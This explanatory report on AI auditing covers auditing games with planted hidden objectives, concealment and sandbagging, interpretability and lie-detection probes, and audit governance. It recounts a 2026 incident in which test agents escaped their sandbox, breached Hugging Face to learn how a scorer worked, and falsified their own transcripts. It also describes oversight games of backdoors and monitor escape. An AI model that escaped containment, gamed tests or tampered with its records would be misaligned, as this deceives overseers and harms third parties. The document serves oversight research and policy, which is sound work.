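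## Planted hidden objectives: what questioning misses and inside access finds

Comparing a live chatbot with an approved copy can't reveal a fault that the copy already had. If a drafting assistant favoured one contractor from its first day, its behaviour wouldn't change in a way the comparison could detect. If training had given it that hidden objective, the auditor would have to find it without knowing what it was or whether it existed.

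Researchers use *auditing games* to measure how well auditors find hidden objectives. One team trains a model to have a particular fault, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Because the organisers know the fault, they can tell whether the auditors missed it, which nobody can do when auditors find nothing wrong with a commercial model.

### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and other researchers at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. They gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting 52 biases in *reward models*, programs that score a model's answers during training. Because of these biases, reward models sometimes give high scores to answers that don't serve the user. The researchers also trained the model to conceal its objective.

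Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) puts the effort at tens of researcher-hours. Access seems to have made the difference. Goyal and colleagues note that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries and read answers failed. But only one team worked without inside access, so its failure could also reflect its members' skill or bad luck.

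People can't play the same auditing game twice because they would know the answer, so Anthropic had an AI agent play it many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its activations, but it often fixed on an early guess. When the researchers ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers had used the same game while developing the agent.

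Human auditors did worse in another 2025 game, in which they had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on certain tests. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five models correctly. Two of the five were deliberately underperforming, so calling all five harmless would have been correct for three.

### Searching the training data and reading the activations

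Anthropic found that tools for searching the training data and for interpreting activations were the key to the 2025 game. Unlike an ordinary text search, *semantic search* can find relevant passages that don't contain the words the auditor types. It converts the query and every passage of the training data into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and returns the closest passages. An auditor who searches for "reasons to prefer one supplier" could find a passage that praises a company in different words. The auditor still needs some idea of what to search for, and a suspicious passage shows only what the model may have learned.

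Activations are harder to read. At each step, a language model represents the text so far as thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning because the model uses it in many combinations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate neural network that learns to rebuild these numbers as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a pattern, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern in the current text. "Sparse" means almost all the strengths are zero, so only a few patterns describe the activations at any point in the text. Researchers look at the passages in which a pattern is strongest and label it with what those passages have in common, such as flattery or tax law. They call a labelled pattern a *feature*.

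In one run, Anthropic's agent inspected the model's activations and began to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. A further check confirmed it. An auditor should always make such a check, because the label on an activation pattern is only a guess about what the pattern represents, and a model can represent a subject without giving slanted answers about it.

With a rented commercial model, the auditor may get neither the training data nor the activations, because developers often refuse to share them.

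### Why random sampling misses rare behaviour

An auditor without these tools can read a large sample of conversations and hope to see the fault. Suppose a model misbehaves in a random one out of every 10,000 conversations. If *p* is that rate, the chance that *n* conversations all look normal is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, the auditor needs

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

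That is about 30,000 conversations. With 1,000, the chance of seeing even one case is below 10%.

The auditor also has to recognise the case. Reading 30,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours. An automated rater would be faster, but nearly all its alarms would be false because the behaviour is so rare. If it detected only half of the real cases, the auditor would need about 60,000 conversations.

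If all 30,000 sampled conversations are clean, the rate of misbehaviour is probably below one in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that holds a million conversations a month could still misbehave in 100 of them. The auditor also has to draw the sample from logs of real use, because invented questions may never trigger the behaviour and some models can detect a test.

An auditor who has a clue about where to look needs far fewer samples. Suppose memos about large contracts make up one in 500 of an assistant's conversations, and the assistant favours a certain supplier in one in 20 of those memos. The overall rate is again one in 10,000, but an auditor who samples only memos about large contracts needs 59 of them.

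Clues matter just as much for detecting secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors who questioned a model found nothing until they knew whom it served, and little after that. They also found that inspecting the training data helped. If a ministry pays a contractor to train a model, the agency could ask to inspect the data before training begins.

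### Testing the auditors' tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test than the 2025 game. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appeared in many answers, while others, such as a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appeared only in certain contexts. They also trained the models not to confess.

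An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Every set let the agent chat with the model, and most included one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, the agent submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of the results.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
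| The model writes the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changes to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the three best set-ups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. Without those prompts, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

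One model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting with the model. When the tool made the model write the users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had trained the model.

None of the three best tools requires the model's weights. This seems to contradict the lesson of the 2025 game, but the agent in this test could not search the training data. The tools do need more access than a public chat window gives, because the auditor must control either the raw text that the model receives or the start of its reply. A ministry's chatbot would not normally allow either, so an agency would have to get this access from the supplier.

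Sparse autoencoders added little overall. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from one run in 16 to eight in 16, but three other tools raised it to 14 or 15. In another case, the features pointed to programming contests, a strong hint that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed it. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable model might make better use of the same clues.

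How the researchers trained a model affected the results at least as much as the tools did. The tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An agency can't know which kind of model it faces. It also couldn't accuse a supplier based on ten guesses, so it would have to test each guess separately.

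Automated auditors add another difficulty because their scores depend on their setup. In Petri, one model invents a scenario and plays everyone in it except the target model, and another model scores the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to measure how readily coding agents cheat on impossible tasks. With one pair of auditor and target, showing the auditor a real software project lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3. With another pair, showing the auditor records of the target's earlier tests raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. A short description of those tests, without the records, produced most of that increase.

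Slater and colleagues found no consistent effect on two other kinds of behaviour, and each average comes from only about 20 conversations. Still, two agencies could audit the same model with the same tool and publish very different scores. An agency that compares models, or versions of one model, should therefore use the same set-up for each.

### Why planted faults may mislead

The success rates in these experiments may not apply to real hidden objectives, because the way researchers plant faults can make them unusually easy to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking cakes. They gave each model and its original version the same random web text and compared the activations for the first few words.

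The differences pointed to the subject of the training, even though the web text was unrelated to it. An AI agent given these differences was more than twice as good at naming the general subject as agents that could only chat, and over 30 times as good at naming details. But when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data, these traces mostly disappeared. Commercial developers train their models on widely varied material, so a real hidden objective might leave much fainter traces.

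Kocher and colleagues developed a method that copes better with mixed data. It uses *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next word or word fragment before it turns them into probabilities. The auditor runs the trained model and its original on the same ordinary text and calculates, for each possible next word *v*,

Δ(v) = logit of v after training − logit of v before training

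A program lists the words whose scores rose most at each position in the text, then finds which words appear on these lists most often. A model trained on false facts about cakes gives "cake" a higher score even in texts about other subjects.

Kocher and colleagues tried this on a replica of the model from the 2025 game. Without any hint about what to look for, a single pass found words related to about a third of the 52 biases and missed the rest. Even so, it would have given the original teams a head start. The method requires the logits of the original model. If a contractor has adapted an openly published model for a ministry, anyone can download the original. For a closed commercial model, only the developer has both versions.

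Planted faults also tend to be simple, because researchers need behaviour they can describe in a sentence to be able to mark the auditors' answers. A real objective might be vaguer, or slightly affect many kinds of responses. On the other hand, researchers often train test models to hide the fault, so an accidental fault may be easier to find because nobody concealed it.

### What access, queries and computing power each buy

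Inside access is difficult to negotiate, so an agency needs to know when it can use more queries or more computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues compared all three resources on three audit tasks. For each task, they trained a small neural network, a *probe*, to do the auditor's work. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many queries or conversations it received, and the probe's size. To vary access, they began with the model's output alone, added its raw scores or word probabilities, and then added its internal layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.

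| | Fairness gap | Falsified audit evidence | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models |
| The probe's task | Estimate the difference between two groups' average results | Decide whether a reported result belongs to the auditor's query | Decide whether a reply is a lie |
| Benefit of more queries or conversations | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | None if the auditor sees only decisions; otherwise useful up to about 100 per model | AUROC rises by 0.17 without internal layers and by 0.06 with them |
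| Benefit of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the first visible layer, and little after that |
| Benefit of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little | AUROC rises by at most 0.035 with the most data |

The *fairness gap* here is the difference in selection rates from the Amsterdam case. It depends only on the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate two averages accurately. An agency that wants to know whether a tool flags migrants more often than other people should ask for thousands of queries before it presses for access to the weights.

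With *falsified audit evidence*, the supplier misreports what the model did. Suppose an agency sends a welfare model the file of an invented applicant. The model flags the file, but the supplier reports the result for a similar file that the model did not flag. The agency receives a plausible "no" and cannot tell from that answer alone which file it belongs to. In the experiment, a probe given only decisions performed at chance (AUROC 0.50), whatever its size and however many queries it received.

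The internal layers helped because the false report contained activations for the wrong file. The layer nearest the input was especially useful, probably because it preserved the most information about the file the model had processed. But a detector with an average AUROC of 0.69 would still make many errors. A more determined supplier might also fabricate activations to match the query, although Goyal and colleagues consider this harder than changing an answer. An agency can avoid much of the problem by running the model itself, or by submitting the same invented files through the ministry's ordinary service and comparing the results.

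For the lie-detection task, the researchers used language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In the training examples, a system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about simple statements. With 3,000 conversations and no access to the internal layers, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one layer, it reached 0.92 using only 100 conversations and 0.98 using 3,000. Access to one layer therefore improved detection more than a 30-fold increase in conversations did.

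These scores depended on the kind of lie. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on kinds of lie included in the probe's training to 0.67 on kinds that were not. In one test, models under pressure lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave in neutral conditions. On that test, the probes for two of the language models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. Training the probe on more conversations usually made it slightly worse at detecting kinds of lie it had not been trained on.

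Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, rather than lying in general. A benefits chatbot that learned in training to mislead claimants would have no such instruction in its system prompt. An agency should test any lie detector on several kinds of lie that its makers did not use, and not treat a low score as proof of honesty.

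The figures for fairness and falsified evidence come from tiny classifiers that received only five numbers about each case, and might differ for a language model. Better probes might also detect more with the same resources.

### Bias that output tests overlook

Goyal and colleagues' fairness task assumes that the auditor knows which group each case belongs to. Language models can also respond to proxies, such as a first name or a way of speaking, and an auditor may not think to test them all. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, developed a method that changes the model's internal representation of a trait instead of the words in the file. For gender, it works as follows:

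1. The auditor runs the model on sentences that range from strongly feminine to strongly masculine language and records its activations.
2. From these, the auditor calculates the direction in which the activations move as the language becomes more feminine. This direction is the *steering vector*.
3. The auditor takes a test file that does not state the person's gender, such as a loan application, and removes whatever its activations already contain along that direction.
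4. The auditor pushes the activations towards the feminine or masculine end by set amounts and records how the model's decision changes.

In symbols, the new activations are

h′ = h − (the part of h that lies along v) + λv

where *h* is the original list of activations, *v* is the steering vector and *λ* runs from −1 to 1. The model's sensitivity to gender is the slope of its decisions plotted against *λ*. A slope near zero means that the decision does not depend on gender as the model represents it.

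The researchers tried this on simulated court cases, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. In credit scoring, changing the stated gender in the file altered Llama 3.1's predicted chance of a bad rating by less than 1 percentage point, but the internal test showed a sensitivity of about 5 points, to men's disadvantage. In the court cases, the legal model Saul-7B judged defendants from a sentence they had spoken. Its conviction rate differed by less than 3 points between speakers of African American English and speakers of mainstream English, but the internal test showed a sensitivity of about 20 points, to Black defendants' disadvantage. On admissions and medical questions, both methods found little bias in most models, so the internal test does not always report substantial bias.

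A slope and a gap between groups are slightly different quantities, so these pairs of numbers allow only a rough comparison of the methods. Pushing activations might also put a model into a state that no real application would produce. Cyberey and colleagues checked this by adding first names to the loan applications instead of stating the applicant's gender. With names used almost exclusively by one sex, Llama 3.1's predictions for women and men differed by 4.3 points, close to the internal result. When they included names for which up to a tenth of bearers are of the other sex, the gap shrank to 1.3 points. The hidden dependence was therefore real, but it mattered mainly for people with strongly gendered names.

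The result for Saul-7B is less certain. When the researchers calculated the steering vector from a different set of texts, the measured sensitivity to race fell from about 20 points to 5. Output tests were even less consistent. When the defendant's race was stated, Saul-7B convicted Black defendants about 15 points less often than white ones, but when dialect was the only clue to race, the bias went the other way. An agency that ran only the test with stated race would have got the direction of the bias wrong for defendants identified only by dialect.

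The method also treats gender and race each as a single scale with two ends, which leaves out many people, and it can't identify which phrases in a file influenced the decision. The tests used only small models, with seven or eight billion weights. An agency could use the internal test to discover that a trait matters, then test names, phrases and other details to find any that produce the same gap in the outputs. The ministry and the people it scored could repeat that second test without access to the model's weights.

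## The Hugging Face breach: an outside inquiry on the developer's terms

The organisers of an auditing game decide in advance what each team may see, but after a real incident the developer usually decides, because it has the models, the logs and the staff who can explain them. The outside investigators of a breach in July 2026 published the terms they had accepted, so that case shows in detail how this works.

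OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could break into software when many of them escaped the isolated environment meant to contain them. They exchanged information on an improvised message board and reached the internet. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

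### Three people, six days, seven questions

OpenAI asked two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR is a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, and Redwood Research studies how to keep such systems under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credit for OpenAI's models.

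They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

- which models took part, and whether OpenAI had meant to release them
- what instructions the agents had received
- what the agents did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they concealed their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test itself contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI requested the last question. The others resembled questions METR had already published for such inquiries, but the investigators did not examine three of METR's topics: whether the breach belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other conditions, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also limited the inquiry to the agents' conduct, excluding OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and planned repairs.

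### Checking whether the evidence was complete

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. Each transcript records an agent's actions and its *chain of thought*, the text in which the model reasons before acting. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators needed to know how much the search had missed.

The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the message board and searched their transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the agent for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the investigators' transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simpler, broader search for agents that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already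 had.

In a new sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to a specific action and probably identified who wrote six more. With 99 of the 100 accounted for, the true share could be from about 95% to almost 100%, so the final set was nearly complete. Any auditor who receives selected records can use this method if there is a second set of records to sample.

The investigators could ask OpenAI for data but not demand it. On 3 August they proposed a much fuller set, but offered to continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full record would take substantial time to reconstruct. It reconsidered after their second draft reported that most of the activity was missing. Wijk and colleagues did not learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have published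 without that finding.

The outside investigators never got to question the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity, and they could not search OpenAI's systems directly. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for them to read in the time they had, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved in the attack. They noticed errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

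### What the inquiry established

About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. But the investigators found from the transcripts that agents had worked out how to generate the required answers within hours of setting up the board. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating.

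For future audits, the most important finding is that agents falsified some of the transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had made the record show one command while a different one ran, or had altered the output. Auditors usually worry that a company will falsify the evidence, but here the system under investigation had done it. The investigators found only small, obvious tests and saw no agent erase its past actions from the real transcript, but they could not rule out better-hidden tampering. A watchdog should therefore require operators to record an agent's actions on a separate system that the agent cannot reach.

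The public learned what OpenAI had done before the breach from the company's own technical report, which the outside investigators did not see before publication. In late May, an internal team had noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. According to OpenAI, a security alert on 27 June led staff to the same test that later produced the attack, and the on-call team advised them that they did not need to stop it. Axios reported these missed warnings in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

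OpenAI deserves credit for publishing facts that embarrassed it, but nobody outside the company could check whether it had listed them all. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt its staff gave the agents. The outside investigators also could not test OpenAI's most reassuring claim, that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had improved the monitor with the hindsight of this incident, so a fair test would use a different kind of incident.

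### OpenAI's reasons and its right to redact

OpenAI gave a reason for most of the limits. It started the period under investigation on 26 June because an agent first gained administrator rights over the message board's software that day, and ended it on 13 July because that was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates suit an inquiry into Hugging Face's losses, but they leave out the first message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the main model after the breach and closed it to its own researchers too. This was a sensible precaution, though a supervised session on an isolated computer might have let investigators test how the model behaved under other instructions.

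OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. Citing intellectual property, it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private version contained over 100. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not describe, and they stated that it had not.

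This statement is a useful safeguard, but the investigators also had a reason to be accommodating. They write that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgement calls in the drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Their admission shows that an auditor who takes no fee can still depend on the company, because the company decides whether to invite outsiders again.

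### What a public investigator could demand

The European Data Protection Supervisor has no authority over OpenAI, but its powers over the EU's institutions show what legal backing would change.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | An investigator with the Supervisor's powers |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the inquiry | OpenAI's invitation | A complaint or the investigator's own decision |
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | Any that bear on a possible breach of the law |
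| Records | What OpenAI supplied on request | Documents and data on demand |
| Premises | Six days by invitation | Entry and inspection without notice |
| The system itself | No access to the main model | Can test a high-risk system, and request source code as a last resort |

A public investigator would also need the power to order a company to preserve its internal records, as the European Commission ordered X to do in the Grok case. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained enough control of its systems that they could have altered the message board before the company copied it on 20 July. An early order would at least prevent further losses.

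Legal powers would not have replaced OpenAI's help. Nine of its researchers explained the data in some depth, and the company gave the investigators ten times their original computing allowance to process it. An official with a warrant but no understanding of the systems might have learned less. The full inquiry METR has in mind would trace the behaviour to particular training runs and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A legal right to continue matters more in an inquiry that long, because the developer may lose interest in cooperating once press coverage fades.

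### The Australian portal

Hugging Face discovered the breach itself. OpenAI's agents also gained access to an Australian government portal in June 2026, but the government learned of this only in September, from OpenAI. Goyal and colleagues list both incidents among the events that led to calls for better independent oversight.

A government that does not know about an intrusion cannot change its passwords, warn the people whose records the portal holds or look for further damage. It may also lose evidence. If a portal deletes its access logs after 60 days, a record from June will be gone by September, and officials will have to rely on the developer's account of what its agents read. On 28 July, OpenAI said that it would notify the owners of affected services directly and that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face intrusion. But a voluntary promise sets no deadline, and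 the developer decides what counts as serious.

Existing reporting laws left large gaps. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, so it did not require a report of the Hugging Face breach. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never sold the main model in this case. When The National (2026) asked the FBI in July whether OpenAI had told federal authorities, the bureau declined to comment.

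A better rule would depend on what the system did. If an AI system enters someone else's computer without permission, the developer should have to tell the owner within days of finding out, whether the model is on sale or still in testing. If the owner is a public body, the national watchdog should get the same notice. Putting this duty only in government contracts would not be enough, because an agent can break into the systems of a government that has no contract with its developer. Governments would still need to monitor their own systems, because developers can report only the intrusions they notice, and OpenAI took a week to notice this one.

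### Evaluators inside the laboratory

One response to the breach was a proposal for *embedded evaluators*, people from an outside organisation who work inside a developer before anything goes wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the proposal in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed itself to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

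An embedded evaluator would already know how the company's records work, whereas METR's team had to learn this in the middle of a crisis. An evaluator with access to the alerts of May and June might also have connected the message board to the later security problems. Developers have already shown that they can grant this much access. Between March and June 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information on how the companies used them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to begin operating without human knowledge. That warning was relevant, although it did not prevent the breach.

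The commitments create no legal right of access, so a company can narrow or end the arrangement. It can also choose which organisation to admit and negotiate what that organisation may publish. The evaluators may become reluctant to criticise colleagues they see every day. Goyal and colleagues describe the alternative as a larger body of outside auditors with more independence but less access. Their experiments on access showed that the better choice depends on the fault the auditor is looking for.

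Embedded evaluators and outside auditors can also check each other. The evaluators could record what they saw and which requests the company refused, and the auditors could test whether the released model behaves as that record describes. Diakopoulos cites research that treats internal and external audits as complementary in this way. A watchdog could protect the evaluators by giving them a legal right to report directly to it, and the developer could not remove that right by contract.

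### Levels, registries and annual audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits, has proposed a scale of four *assurance levels*. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that developers already commission. The highest would give governments enough confidence to rely on the results in an international agreement. Readers could use the level to judge how far to trust an audit. The METR inquiry would probably rank low despite its skilled staff, because the investigators had six days on site and could not verify the company's claims about its safeguards. However, the scale would not give auditors access, and a developer could still shop for a lenient auditor at the level it wants.

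California's Assembly Bill 1405 provides for a public registry where AI auditors enrol and people can report an auditor's misconduct. This would help a ministry that cannot judge an auditor's record itself. But enrolment does not prove skill, and a registry does not assign auditors to companies or give them access to a company's files.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual audits of AI developers from 2028, so developers will no longer be able to avoid an audit by not inviting one. The value of these audits will still depend on who selects the auditor, whether the auditor can see internal models, and how much of the result the public can read. Annual timing is also a weakness, because the agents built their first message board in May and attacked Hugging Face in July, and the whole episode could have fallen between two audits. The law would need continuous monitoring and a duty to report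 incidents alongside it.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, describes it as voluntary. It therefore gives an auditor no legally enforceable right of access, and the public no right to the findings. It may be mainly useful as a public promise that journalists and investors can hold against a company that breaks it.

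### Who pays, and who chooses

None of these measures by itself removes the conflict that arises when an auditor depends on the company it examines. The main ways of organising an audit each move that dependence somewhere else:

| Who chooses and pays the auditor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer does both | Fast access and helpful staff | A critical auditor may lose the contract |
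| The developer invites an auditor funded by others | The auditor has no fee to lose | A critical auditor may not be invited again |
| A public agency chooses, and developers pay a fixed levy | The developer cannot punish a critical auditor | The agency must know enough to choose well |
| The agency uses its own staff | The public controls the questions | Skilled staff are scarce, and politicians may interfere |

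The third arrangement is probably the best for an agency that cannot recruit a large technical team. The levy should go into a common fund, so that no auditor's income depends on pleasing one company. The auditor's contract should run for several years, because a new team would otherwise spend much of its time learning how the developer's systems work. The agency itself would still need protection, since the US president has shown how quickly a government can disable a watchdog.

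### Trade secrets and leaks

Developers have good reasons not to give auditors everything. Details of how OpenAI trained its research model could help competitors, and a description of how its agents broke out could help criminals. Auditors can also leak information. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers were systematically probing its public systems and that, around the same time, a fault in its website had exposed unpublished evaluation data. The database included some sensitive data about models, which METR had put there by accident. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault.

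The risk of leaks is a reason to control how auditors handle the material rather than to keep them out. METR's team read the transcripts at OpenAI's offices, which reduced the number of copies that could leak. Limiting auditors to ordinary queries does not remove the risk, because Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used queries alone to extract training data or copy a model's abilities.

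Redaction needs a similar compromise. The auditor could send the full report to the watchdog and publish a version without the trade secrets. If the auditor and the developer disagreed about a passage, the watchdog would decide. The published version would state the subject and approximate length of each cut. Under these rules, OpenAI could still have kept its training methods private, but it would have had to persuade the auditor or the watchdog that 30 quotations were enough.

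## Auditing systems more capable than the auditor

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. A public agency with full legal powers would face the same difficulty if it audited a system that works faster and knows more than its staff. The capability gap creates three separate problems:

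- The auditor may be unable to judge the system's work.
- The system may recognise the audit and behave differently during it.
- The AI tools that help the auditor keep up may share the system's faults.

### Games between unequal models

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well weaker language models supervise stronger ones by having them play four games. In each game, a "Houdini" tries to defeat supervision and a "Guard" tries to stop it:

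- In *Mafia*, five villagers (the Guards) discuss which player is secretly eliminating them, then vote.
- In *Debate*, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question, and the Guard decides who is right.
- In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini hides a fault in a program that otherwise works, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In *Wargames*, the Houdini plays an AI that tries to escape from a company, the Guard plays its monitor, and a third model decides whether it escaped.

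The researchers gave the players *Elo ratings*, the system that chess players use. If *E*ᴳ is the Guard's rating in a game and *E*ᴴ the Houdini's, the share of games the Guard should win is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Eᴴ − Eᴳ)/400))

If the Guard is 400 points behind the Houdini, the exponent is 1 and the Guard wins 1/11 of the games, or about 9%. The Guard wins about 24% of games if it is 200 points behind, and about 1% if it is 800 points behind.

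A 400-point lead in general ability can become a larger or smaller lead in a particular game. Engels and colleagues took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They then calculated separate ratings for each model's play as Guard and as Houdini, and fitted lines to show how much performance in each role improves with general ability.

| Game | Effect of greater general ability | Guard's estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
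|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both roles improve, the Guard faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | The judge improves, the debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The Houdini improves steeply, the Guard hardly at all | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The Guard improves, the Houdini barely changes | 9.4% |

These percentages are estimates from the fitted lines, not the results of actual matches. At this gap, the debate judge would do hardly better than guessing. Debate looks much safer than the other games because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while a random player would almost never win the others.

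The low estimates have different causes. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of their altered programs worked. Among working programs, a stronger model's backdoor was no more likely to get past the Guard. In Wargames, more capable monitors did better, but more capable escaping AIs did not, so the escaping side must have had a large advantage from the start.

The estimates also assume *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, with the best number of steps for each game. Every step has to succeed. If the game favours neither role when players are equally able, a single check across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, while two checks across 200 points each both succeed only about 6% of the time (24% × 24%). If the game favours the Guard by 400 points, the single check succeeds 50% of the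 time and the two checks both succeed about 58% of the time (76% × 76%). An agency would therefore gain from a chain of intermediate models only where checking is easier than cheating.

The games are much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a human programmer, and the models are now old. An agency should not treat 9.4% or 51.7% as a forecast, but it can apply the idea behind the slopes by preferring checks in which extra ability helps the checker more than the system. On some tasks, extra ability also stops helping beyond a certain point. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is far more intelligent, and a more capable model has no advantage when an inspector checks its addition.

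### Giving the weaker judge a critic

Newer evidence on debate is more encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a setup in which a strong model solved programming and logic problems and argued for its answers, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. In some runs, the strong model also acted as a critic that agreed or disagreed with the answer.

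The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points. The score combines the judge's success on correct and incorrect answers, and it rose mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong answers. One of these judges, Gemini 3 Flash, solved only 12.5% of the logic problems itself, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose answers it judged, solved 62.5%. A critic can therefore help a judge evaluate work that the judge could not have done itself.

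In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion instead of checking it. An agency could test both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic. A single critique produced most of the benefit, so the agency would not need a long debate.

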